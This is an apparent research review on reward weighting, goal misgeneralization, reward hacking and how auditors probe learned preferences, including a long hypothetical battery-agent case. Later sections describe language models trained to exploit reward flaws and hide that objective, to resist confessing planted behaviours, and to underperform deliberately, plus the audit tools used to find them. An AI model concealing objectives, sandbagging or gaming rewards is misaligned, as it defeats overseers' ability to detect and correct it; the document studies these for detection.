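They trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. In ordinary training, the correctness reward levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward continued to vary. Their rule then shifts most of the weight to format because the format reward still varies, rather than because anyone judged format more important.

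The designers intended this shift. They argue that once a reward has levelled off, its remaining variation is mostly noise, so training should concentrate on what the model can still learn. The shift seems to have helped slightly. Benchmark accuracy rose from 32.55 percent under GRPO with equal weights to 33.53 percent for the smaller model, and from 36.27 to 36.35 percent for the larger one.

However, the CV can't distinguish an objective the model has mastered from one it is stuck on. If all the answers in a batch are equally good, or equally bad, the standard deviation is zero and so is the weight. The CV also depends on where a scale starts. Suppose correctness scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while format scores have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 each. Correctness then gets 9 percent of the weight. Adding 5 points to every correctness score would cut this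 to 5 percent, even though the answers haven't changed. He and colleagues acknowledge the problem with shifted scales and let developers multiply the automatic weights by fixed priorities of their own.

Noise is another concern for methods that recalculate weights at every step. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) found that rewards fluctuated too much during training for single-step values to reliably indicate progress. Its reweighting method compares windows of 25 steps.

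Objectives that are easy to learn have tended to lose weight. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. Their weighting rule raises an objective's weight if learning it would change the model a lot and help with the other objectives. All three weights began at about one third. The model soon learned to be concise, and the weight on conciseness fell to about 0.2. Most of the lost weight went to accuracy, which was harder to learn.

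The resulting models averaged 83.6 percent accuracy with 650-token answers, compared with 83.0 percent and 861 tokens under equal fixed weights. Lu and colleagues report no exploitation. *JudgePanel* (2026), a method for training a language model to evaluate answers, also shifts weight from rewards that have reached their targets to those that lag behind.

These methods choose one set of weights for each training step, and the weights aren't used after training. *Meta-Aligner* (2026) is more like the battery agent because its network produces separate weights for each prompt, much as the preference function does for each state. But the network is also trained to keep those weights close to a reference set derived from reward models, an outside standard that survival training doesn't provide.

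Even a weight that people choose by hand can be a poor guide to a model's behaviour. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to produce formal descriptions of business processes. In one version, correct syntax made up 60 percent of the reward weight. That version scored 0.662 on syntax, compared with 0.926 for one without that emphasis, because the model had settled into a narrow range of outputs that mostly broke the rules. No upper level had learned the weight or exploited anything.

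## What happens when the correlation behind a preference breaks?

An agent that relies on an accidental correlation in its training environment can keep its skills when the correlation breaks but use them for the wrong purpose. Its training scores don't reveal this risk, because the correlation held in the episodes that produced them. Researchers have shown this failure in video games, mazes and language models. Nobody appears to have tested the battery agent for it, but we can make some fairly specific predictions from the rules of its environment.

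### How a cue can replace the goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running right earned the same reward as going for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end. They still handled the obstacles well, so they hadn't lost their skill.

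This failure is called goal misgeneralization. It can happen only if training is varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new levels, and some substitute goal matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. The agent is more likely to learn the substitute if it is simpler than the intended goal or leads to reward more often.

A preference function could make the same mistake. Suppose that throughout training, a lamp on the battery box glows whenever the box contains batteries. Half the episodes begin with a full box and half with an empty one, and the function chooses one preference for each whole episode. The survival times below are invented.

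| Battery box | Full priority on energy | Full priority on achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 12 steps | 6 steps |
| Empty | 1 step | 6 steps |

One rule produces a preference for energy when the box contains a battery, and another does so when the lamp glows. In training, the two rules produce the same preference in every episode, so both average 9 steps. Then the lamp breaks and glows at random. The battery rule still averages 9 steps, but the lamp rule drops to 6.25. If the lamp glowed only when the box was empty, the lamp rule would average 3.5.

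More training episodes of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two rules produce the same weights, actions and rewards. The algorithm therefore doesn't favour either rule, and the result depends on which input the network picks up more easily. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general result that if a training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

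A few exceptions to the correlation can make a difference. If the lamp were wrong in 2 percent of training episodes, the lamp rule would average 8.89 steps instead of 9. The gap is small, but it means training can favor the correct rule. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level learned to find them anywhere. Sometimes more variety is needed. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, it kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

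The CoinRun agent, like the upper level of the battery agent, used an actor-critic method, and its actor and critic learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept running right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. A critic's estimates may therefore be a poor guide to what the actor has learned to respond to.

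### Keys and chests

In CoinRun, running right was useful only because of where the coin was, whereas the battery agent needs energy to survive. Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments is closer to the battery agent's situation. An agent moved through mazes containing keys and chests. Each key opened one chest and disappeared when used, and the agent earned a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

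An agent does well to collect every key when a maze has 3 keys and 6 chests, because each key can open a chest. With 6 keys and 3 chests, half of the keys are useless, yet in the test mazes the agent went out of its way to pick up every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

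The agent's average return was much lower than in training. This alone doesn't prove that it had the wrong goal, because the two kinds of maze differ in other ways. Its detours to collect useless keys are better evidence, because they show that it could still find its way around.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returns to this game and compares the true goal with one that rewards keys as well as chests. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals lead to nearly the same behaviour. An agent that values keys picks them up a little too early but still opens chests. In most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, the same agent makes long detours for keys and reaches the chests late. Training has little chance to correct the mistake except on levels of the second kind.

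The battery puzzle is partly similar because the weight on energy stays high after energy has become unobtainable. But the agent in the maze pursues its useless keys and scores worse for it, while the battery agent has no battery to pursue. The battery agent's odd weights also appeared under the rules it was trained on, where they may have helped it survive. A change in the rules could turn any such benefit into a loss.

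### Newer agents and language models

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that maze agents have quite orderly preferences outside their training conditions. They trained each agent to reach an object with a particular shape and colour, and trained some of them on a second object afterwards. Then they placed two objects in a maze and counted how often the agent reached each one first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs.

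They gave each object a score for each agent and used the difference between two scores to predict the agent's choice, much as the Bradley–Terry model does for human judgements. In about 90 percent of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Nothing in training had required such consistency. Orderly preferences are therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned the intended ones, and the same is true of the battery agent's regular switching.

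It is hard to guess which cue an agent will adopt. Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape more than colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, following colour over shape.

Language models can also go after objects that only look useful. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grids. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. Three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards the key, though such moves were rare and some would have gone in that direction by chance.

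In a grid with two equally short routes, the model took the one with a useless key 67.3 percent of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs with a key in the grid and 75.5 percent of runs without one. With about 100 runs of each kind, a gap that small could easily be chance, so the experiment gives better evidence that the key draws the model than that it lowers its success rate. The researchers prompted the model but did not train it on these grids, so its tendency to go for keys may come from earlier training, in which keys usually open something.

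In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) produced a much larger effect by building models to fail. They taught a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions in two roles. As "Alice", it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B. As "Bob", it did the opposite. At first the model chose each role about half the time.

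They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. The model soon answered almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on label A and fell from 0.40 to zero on label B, although the questions were identical. Training on label B instead had the reverse effect. The same pattern appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

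Reinforcement learning selected among existing behaviours here, as it did in the battery agent. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove what happens in a simplified model with fixed behaviours and a learned probability for each. Behaviours that earn less than the best in training die out. If two are equally good, training widens the lead of the one that starts out more likely, so an accidental difference at the start can grow into a strong tendency. The proof doesn't transfer directly to the battery agent, because its weights apply to objectives and are not probabilities of behaviours. The experiment shows that improvement under one condition can remove an ability under another, but since the models were designed for this, it doesn't show how often this happens without such design.

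### Reward models that learn the wrong cue

The maze and CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal even though their rewards were correct. When a reward model supplies the reward, the reward itself can depend on a misleading cue. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks using 52,326 pairwise comparisons of examples. The preferences came from a programmed true reward rather than from people, so the researchers knew exactly what the models should have learned. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

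| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, most of the recorded movements approached the patient's mouth from the front, so moving the spoon backward usually brought it closer. The reward model learned to reward backward movement instead of closeness, and the resulting policy tried to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast arm movements were weakly correlated with high rewards, so the robot folded its arm and spun. The learned reward averaged 45.0 for this spinning policy and only 3.4 for the successful one.

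The reward models scored well on new comparisons because those comparisons came from the same kinds of behaviour as the training data. Optimisation then led the robots to behaviour that was rare in that data. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching robot but didn't help with feeding, where the model needed the misleading input. Hiding a relevant input was also harmful. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, success at feeding fell from 97.3 to 4.0 percent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it.

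In these experiments, the score was learned, and the policy exploited its errors. In the battery agent, the score is correct, and any exploitation comes from the learned preference function. Another difference is that a feeding robot that moves its spoon behind the patient's head fails at its task when tested, whereas the battery agent passes a survival test.

### Does the battery case count as reward hacking?

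Reward hacking usually means scoring well on a proxy for the real goal while doing badly on the goal itself. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define this precisely using a base policy, which represents the ordinary behaviour designers have in mind when they choose the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition and calls the base policy the reference policy.

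Let R be the true reward and R̃ the proxy. The proxy must first be a reasonable one, meaning that the two rewards have a positive correlation r when the reference policy is in control:

r = E[ (R̃ − m̃) / σ̃ × (R − m) / σ ] > 0

E is the average over the states and actions that the reference policy produces, with earlier steps counting for more. The means of the two rewards over those states and actions are m̃ and m, and σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations. Reward hacking occurs if a policy π, optimised for the proxy, then earns less true reward than the reference policy:

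J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R)

J is the average discounted reward. The definition requires a correlation because it would otherwise include absurd proxies, such as the true reward multiplied by −1. It also includes a comparison with the reference policy, so that a mediocre result doesn't count as hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues simulated a motorway on which an algorithm controlled a few of the cars. The true goal was to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with less commuting time. But when the researchers optimised for speed, the controlled cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the motorway could move freely. The true reward became about 25 times as negative as under ordinary driving. The true reward also fell below the reference level in their simulations of a pandemic, insulin treatment and tomato watering, and in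 the training of a language model.

If the battery agent's designers want only survival, its training can't meet this definition, because the proxy and the true reward are the same. In that case r is 1, and a policy that earns more of one earns more of the other. The agent with the learned preference function also outlives every agent that would make a natural reference policy.

The answer can change if the designers also want fruit. The reference policy here is the even split between achievement and energy in the basic world. The reference agent lived for 12.88 steps and collected 1.75 fruits, while the agent with the learned function lived for 14.97 steps and collected 1.37. If the true reward is steps survived plus a fixed value per fruit, the agent with the learned function does worse than the reference agent once a fruit is worth more than about 5.5 steps. Survival would still qualify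 as a correlated proxy, because the reference agent collects its fruit on steps that it survives and nearly always ends with a call for help. For the direct survival controller, which collected only 0.09 fruits, the threshold is about 1.9 steps.

Whether the learned function counts as reward hacking also depends on the reference policy. The battery rule achieved 14.53 steps and 1.24 fruits, and the learned function does better on both. It would therefore not be reward hacking relative to that rule, whatever positive value is placed on fruit.

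Laidlaw and colleagues' definition covers only states, actions and rewards, so neither comparison concerns what the weights mean. In the battery puzzle, the correlation that fails is between a high energy weight and searching for energy. An agent can lose that correlation completely without meeting the definition.

### Untested predictions for the battery agent

Liu and colleagues warn of "out-of-distribution preference drift", in which the function returns unexpected weights in states that its training covered poorly or not at all. This can happen without any change to the function. Its weights sum to 1 in every state, so its output looks as orderly in an unfamiliar state as in a familiar one.

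New rules can also change the consequences of familiar weights, and a new controller can map those weights to different actions. The following predictions concern the basic world and are untested. Those that don't involve further training assume the preference function stays unchanged.

**Batteries reappear.** If the box refills a few steps after the agent empties it, and the agent can see the new batteries, a function that responds to the number of batteries should give energy priority again. The agent should then fetch a battery if it has enough energy to reach the box, and the energy weight would regain its intended meaning.

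However, the function may have learned to use other cues. The tree always starts with at least one fruit, and the agent probably collects most of its fruit after the batteries are gone. An empty tree would then usually accompany an empty box, so the function could use the tree as a cue, like the lamp in the earlier example. After a refill, the agent could face an empty tree and a full box, a combination that was rare in training. If the function relies on the tree, it will give energy too little weight, and the agent will miss batteries it could have reached.

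No box ever refilled during training, so an agent that favours energy while the box is empty can't have learned to wait for new batteries. But a refill could also make its odd weights look sensible, as if it had been waiting for one.

If asking for help still uses 1 point of energy but no longer ends the episode, all actions are equally good for survival once the box is empty. The odd weights would then lose any advantage they had from preventing early calls for help. The battery rule's agent would live for 5 steps after its last battery, or about 15.98 steps in total. An agent with constant energy priority should survive equally long, up from 11.98 steps.

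Since 15.98 is almost the maximum, the learned function's lead over the battery rule should disappear. If the function's own result rises from 14.97 steps to nearly 16, early calls for help explain almost all of its shortfall. If it hardly rises, the agent must be losing time elsewhere, for instance by taking batteries too soon or missing them.

In the advanced world, the same change might make the odd weights harmful. Asking for help would become a safe way to stay in place outside the danger zone, but a weight that keeps the agent moving could take it into the zone.

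If the inner controller is retrained and its new forecasts for an empty box are accurate, a high energy weight should make the agent ask for help at once. An agent that gave energy full priority right after its last battery would live four steps fewer than it could have. The average loss would depend on how often the preference function favours energy when the box is empty.

Further training of the preference function should reverse the loss, because survival would now favour achievement in those states. Brown and Young's results give some reason for caution, because their agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second. But the second stage of training often did nothing to discourage the old goal, whereas calling for help early would directly reduce the battery agent's reward.

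A preference function retrained for one new condition could also fail in the next. In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues labeled the questions with years. Training on 2025 improved the model's answers for that year but not for 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 didn't help with 2027. Again, they had built the model to behave this way.

Replacing the controller with an equally good one would test more directly whether the function exploits particular errors. Liu and colleagues expect sensible preferences to develop with any suitable controller, but they are referring to a function trained together with that controller. A new controller trained by the same method from a different random starting point would probably make errors in different states. If the old function depends on the old controller's errors, the agent should die sooner with the new controller, even if both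 controllers do equally well under fixed preferences.

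## How can an auditor find out what a learned preference does?

An auditor can read every preference the battery agent adopts, but needs experiments to find out what the preferences do. The agent's weights are visible and its simulator can restart from any state, so these experiments are fairly easy. They are much harder with a language model, which has no visible weights for its objectives.

### What a log contains

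Liu and colleagues point out that their agent leaves a chain of states, preferences and actions, which an auditor can examine afterwards. The log below is invented and covers the end of an episode in the basic world with two batteries in the box.

| Step | Energy before acting | Batteries left | Preference (achievement, energy) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 1 | (0.05, 0.95) | Collect battery |
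| 12 | 5 | 0 | (0.98, 0.02) | Move left |
| 13 | 4 | 0 | (0.97, 0.03) | Collect fruit |
| 14 | 3 | 0 | (0.04, 0.96) | Move up |
| 15 | 2 | 0 | (0.03, 0.97) | Move down |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | (0.02, 0.98) | Ask for help |

From step 14 on, the agent gives energy nearly all the weight even though the box is empty. Without the preference column, an auditor would see only two aimless moves and a call for help, so the log is useful for finding suspicious moments.

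When an agent does something unexpected, Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether its preference was unusual, whether the preference was reasonable in that state, and whether the inner controller responded as intended. The log is enough for the first check. For the other two, the auditor has to know what the agent would have done at that step with a different preference, which the log doesn't contain because it never happened.

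Inspecting the network that produced the weights doesn't help much either. The layer sizes that Liu and colleagues list for the basic world give it about 1.7 million adjustable parameters, or roughly 24 for every possible state. The network outputs two readable numbers, but it contains no readable rule such as "favour energy below 3 points".

The small size of the basic world partly makes up for this. An auditor can calculate the function's output for all of its roughly 70,000 states, including those that never came up in testing. The advanced world has several thousand times as many, so sampling is more practical there.

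A useful log should also record exact weights. In the basic world, Liu and colleagues' reference points group together all energy weights above 0.95, but when the agent has one point of energy left, the difference between 0.95 and 0.999 could decide whether it asks for help. The log should also include the controller's scores for all six actions, so that the auditor can see how close each decision was.

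### Do the weights control behaviour?

An auditor can apply the controllability measure that de las Heras Molins and colleagues proposed in May 2026 by running the agent under many fixed preferences. For each objective, Spearman's rank correlation then compares the ranking by weight with the ranking by average return:

ρ = covariance of the two sets of ranks / product of their standard deviations

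The result is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

An invented example shows why the field's usual measures can miss a failure. Suppose an agent follows its preferences exactly backwards, earning 10 points of energy and no achievement when achievement has full priority, and 10 points of achievement and no energy when energy has full priority.

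Hypervolume measures the region of outcomes that at least one of the agent's results matches or beats. The backward agent has the same two results as an obedient one, so it gets the same hypervolume. Expected utility is 10 for both agents because it pairs each preference with the best result on the list, although the backward agent actually scores 0. The backward agent's rank correlation is −1 for both objectives.

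De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested the measures on versions of Tetris, Snake and a battle game between two teams of five. They trained an agent that takes preference weights as an input and compared it with agents that ignore them. They trained each type of agent 30 times per game, selected the best run, and tested it under 30 evenly spaced preferences. The table compares the agent that uses the weights with an ordinary single-reward agent that has no preference input.

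| Game | Hypervolume, uses weights | Hypervolume, ignores weights | Expected utility, uses weights | Expected utility, ignores weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle game | 0.37 | 1.33 | 1.69 | 2.31 |
| Snake | 1.02 | 1.17 | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Tetris | 0.43 | 0.13 | 5.82 | 5.68 |

In two of the three games, the agent that nobody can steer does better on both measures. It may well be the better player, but a buyer who wanted an adjustable agent and relied on these measures would choose the wrong one.

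The rank correlations are more informative. In Tetris, they were 0.87 for clearing several lines at once, 0.73 for dropping pieces quickly and 0.70 for rotating them, so all three weights worked roughly as intended. In the battle game, the correlations were 0.74 for gaining experience and 0.52 for avoiding death, but only 0.06 for destroying towers, so that weight had almost no effect.

In Snake, one objective was inverted. The more weight the agent gave to eating the remains of other snakes, the less it tended to earn from them. The correlation between weight and reward was −0.66 for eating remains, −0.16 for eating food and 0.96 for avoiding collisions. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem in the reward design. Eating remains earns 0.01 points, while a collision loses 1 point. Because the weights sum to 1, raising the weight on remains usually lowers the weight on collisions,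 so the snake may crash more often and have less time to eat.

The three Snake correlations average about 0.05, which would hide both the weight that works well and the one that works backwards. An auditor should report each objective separately. The Snake results also rest on only four episodes per preference, compared with 2,048 in Tetris, though each Snake episode had 256 snakes.

### Why the battery agent would pass

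The averages Liu and colleagues published are enough to run a rough version of this test on their inner controller. Fruit can stand in for the return on achievement, batteries for energy, and steps in the danger zone for safety.

| World | Achievement weight and fruit | Energy weight and batteries | Safety weight and steps in the danger zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.00 | 0.85 | None |
| Advanced | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.79 |

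The last correlation should be negative, because more weight on safety should keep the agent out of the zone. The controller looks highly controllable even in the advanced world, where Liu and colleagues noticed the odd energy weights.

The test can miss the fault because an agent with a constant preference rarely reaches the states in question, and more episodes of the same kind wouldn't help.

Ranking also hides small faults. If a fault lowers the average fruit count for one of the eleven preferences in the basic world just enough for it to swap places with its neighbour in the ranking, the correlation falls only from 1 to 0.99.

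A more local test would start the agent in a chosen state, such as one with an empty box and 3 points of energy, and keep each preference fixed from there. Full priority on energy would lower the energy return, which it is supposed to raise, if it made the agent keep moving until its energy ran out. The agent would then lose 3 points of energy reward instead of the 1 it would lose by asking for help at once.

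The auditor should also change preferences partway through an episode, as the learned function does. In one 1,000-step Tetris episode, De las Heras Molins and colleagues moved all the weight to rotating pieces halfway through. After a slight delay, which they attributed to the network's memory, the agent rotated pieces much more often. For the battery agent, the important time to test a change is after the last battery.

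### Finding the odd states

A full audit of the battery agent would have to distinguish between near-ties on the last point of energy, weights that make no difference, and faulty forecasts caused by poor coverage. Liu and colleagues do not report the tests described below, but the basic world is small enough that an auditor could run all of them.

The auditor would start by counting the states in which the box is empty and energy has most of the weight, using a cutoff fixed in advance, perhaps an energy weight of 0.9. The auditor should break this count down by the agent's remaining energy and also record the total number of empty-box states at each energy level. Otherwise, a large count at one level might only mean that the agent was often at that level when the box was empty.

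If odd preferences appeared almost only on the last point of energy, that would suggest near-ties as the cause. If many appeared at 2 points or more, the remaining explanations would be faulty forecasts and weights that make no difference.

The auditor should repeat the count for all five training runs. If the odd preferences appear in every run, survival training probably favours them or at least tends to leave them in place. If they appear in only one run, they are more likely to be an accident of that run, although the accident could still have given the agent a useful exploit.

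Liu and colleagues analysed 100 episodes in the advanced world, which is too few to detect rare preferences reliably. If an odd preference appeared in 1 percent of episodes, there would be about a 37 percent chance that 100 episodes contained no example of it. With 1,000 episodes, that chance would be less than 1 in 20,000.

### Listing the controller's actions

For each odd state, the auditor would then list the action the controller takes under every preference. In the basic world, weights in steps of 0.01 give 101 preferences. Covering all the states therefore takes about 7 million calculations, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

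If all 101 preferences lead to the same action, the energy weight makes no difference in that state. If they lead to different actions, the auditor needs to check whether the forecasts behind them are right. For example, an agent might have 3 points of energy, an empty box and full priority on energy. The network's forecasts in this example are invented.

| Action | Accurate energy forecast | Network's energy forecast |
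|---|---|---|
| Ask for help | −1 | −1.4 |
| Move left | about −2 | −1.2 |

The agent should ask for help, but it moves left because the network is wrong about both actions. This result would support the explanation that faulty forecasts keep the agent moving. With only 1 point of energy left, the two actions would be nearly equal in value, so a similar error would only decide between two close options.

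In states where the rules don't give the correct forecast so easily, the auditor can measure it by restarting the simulator in that state and having the agent take the action, then keep acting on the same preference. The auditor can then compare the discounted rewards with the forecast being checked.

### Measuring coverage

A wrong forecast may have a cause other than poor coverage. The network might have had plenty of training in that state but fitted it badly, for instance because errors on large rewards elsewhere mattered more during training.

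To test Liu and colleagues' explanation, the auditor needs the inner controller's training records. These should be used to count how often training reached each state and how often Envelope Q-learning paired that state with each preference. If forecasts are bad where these counts are low and good where they are high, the explanation gains support. Large errors in states with plenty of training would be evidence against it.

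The auditor has to compare similar states. States near the end of an episode are rarer than those at the beginning, but they also differ in energy, batteries and fruit. It would be better to compare states that came up often in training with states that came up rarely, all with an empty box and the same amount of energy. In the advanced world, most individual states will never have come up in training, so the auditor would have to group them.

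If the training records no longer exist, the auditor could train several new controllers by the same method from different random starting points. If their forecasts for a state differed widely, that would suggest that training didn't determine the forecast there. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because they could all have learned the same error.

### Changing only the batteries

The tests so far concern what the energy weight does. To investigate why the preference function outputs a particular weight, the auditor can change one feature of the state at a time. For example, if the function outputs an energy weight of 0.97 when the box is empty, the auditor would put one battery in the box, leave everything else unchanged and calculate the new preference.

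If the energy weight stays near 0.97, the function isn't distinguishing between an empty and a full box in this situation. The high weight may just carry over from states with batteries, which would fit the explanations in which the weight has little or no effect on survival. A function that exploits a faulty forecast could give the same result if it also favours energy when a battery is available.

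A fall in the energy weight would be more revealing. Adding a battery should make energy more attractive, so a fall would suggest that the function has learned a special use for the energy weight when the box is empty, as we would expect if it relies on faulty forecasts in that case.

The auditor could then vary the agent's energy and the fruit on the tree in the same way. If emptying the tree changes the energy weight much more than emptying the box does, the function may be using fruit as a cue for batteries.

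Some changes create states that can't occur, and the function's output in such a state may be arbitrary. In the basic world, for example, an agent can't have 6 points of energy and an empty box. Changing one input may require changing another, so the auditor should make each change in the simulator rather than edit the list of 19 inputs by hand.

### Replacing the preference

An auditor can measure whether the odd preference helps the agent survive by saving the state and running the rest of the episode twice, once with the learned preference and once with full priority on achievement. Nothing in the basic world is random after the start of an episode, so a single pair of runs gives an exact answer for that state.

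If an agent with 3 points of energy and an empty box lives for 3 more steps with the learned preference but only 1 with achievement priority, the learned preference has gained it 2 steps. This supports the idea that the function exploits something in the controller. If the agent lives equally long with both, the learned preference was harmless in that state. If it lives longer with achievement priority, the learned preference is a mistake rather than an exploit.

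The auditor should also test other preferences. If the agent survives all 3 steps only with energy weights above 0.9, the need to survive explains why training produced a preference for energy. If half of all preferences work equally well, survival only required avoiding some bad preferences, and the choice of energy was arbitrary.

How long the replacement lasts also matters. Replacing the preference for one step isolates a single decision, but the learned function sets the preference again on the next step and may produce another odd one. Replacing it in every later state with an empty box measures the combined effect. An auditor who runs only the second test could attribute a gain from several decisions to just one.

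In the advanced world, agents can die by chance in the danger zone, so single comparisons are unreliable. Given the spread that Liu and colleagues report, an auditor would have to run each agent for about 4,100 independent episodes before a difference the size of the learned function's small lead over the battery rule was twice its standard error. Using the same random draws for both versions should reduce that number.

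### Changing the rules

The auditor can test an explanation further by changing the rule or component it depends on. For example, the auditor can let the episode continue after a call for help, or replace the controller with an equally good one. If the odd preferences stop helping with the new controller, they probably relied on the old controller's errors.

The auditor should repeat the replacement test under the new rule. Comparing average survival before and after the change isn't enough, because the new rule affects the whole episode. If the odd preference gains 2 steps under the old rules but none when the agent can ask for help safely, that is strong evidence that it worked by preventing early calls. If it still gains 2 steps under the new rule, it might instead be steering the agent away from danger.

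The audit may well find different causes in different states. A fair report would give the share of odd preferences that lengthen survival, the share that make no difference and the share that do harm.

### Searching for hidden objectives in language models

An auditor of the battery agent knows which preferences look odd and what effect they should have under the rules, but an auditor of a language model often has to discover first that there is a problem. Researchers test whether this is possible by planting an objective in a model and asking investigators to find it without telling them what it is.

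In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran such a test with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams detected the objective. This is encouraging, but four teams are a small sample, and participants in such a test know there is something to find. In another 2025 test, by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could only question the models failed to identify the ones deliberately underperforming.

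Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country's interests, in versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. It questioned a model and then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The investigator made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tools.

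| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with automatically generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing a prepared start to an answer, with automatically generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

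The investigator could have an ordinary conversation with the model in every case, and each of the other rows shows the effect of adding one tool. The best tools prompt the model to produce text outside its usual role, where it may reveal what it learned in training. Without the automatically generated prompts, the same three tools did no better than conversation, partly because the investigator often didn't use them or used them badly.

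Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It was 22.2 percent for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and whose further training had explicitly penalised confessions. No tool raised the hardest group's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over conversation alone.

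Looking inside the models sometimes helped. In one model that was biased against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts with conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable topics. But it found the bias in 15 of 16 attempts with each of two tools that only prompt the model, and across all the models the best prompting tools did better than the internal ones.

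Evidence was often not enough to identify a planted behaviour. One model had learned to become increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. The summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for an attempt to please the user. An auditor who interprets the battery agent's return to energy as hunger could make the same kind of mistake.

These success rates may not apply to objectives that a model develops by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with narrow extra training, which may leave traces that are unusually easy to find. Their main results also come from only one base model. However, a more capable investigator would probably make better use of the tools.

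### Preferences inferred from a model's choices

Researchers can also ask a language model to choose between outcomes and infer a preference from its choices, called an elicited preference. This differs from the battery agent's preference, which is a set of numbers the agent uses to select an action.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models choices between pairs from a set of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. From each model's answers, they estimated an average utility μ for each outcome, meaning how much the model values it, and a variance σ² for how much that value fluctuates. The probability of choosing x over y is then:

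P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. The probability is 50 percent if the averages are equal and about 84 percent if x's average is higher by one standard deviation of the difference.

Larger models' choices fitted such a ranking better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of options formed a cycle (x preferred to y, y to z and z to x). When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time. Some of the inferred values were disturbing. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives.

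Mazeika and colleagues present each pair of outcomes in both orders and combine the answers. This is a sensible way to remove order bias from the ranking, but it can hide how much the order affected the answers. A model that always picks the option labelled "A" would choose each outcome half the time and look indifferent, even though its choice depended on the label. An auditor should therefore also report how often the order changed the answer.

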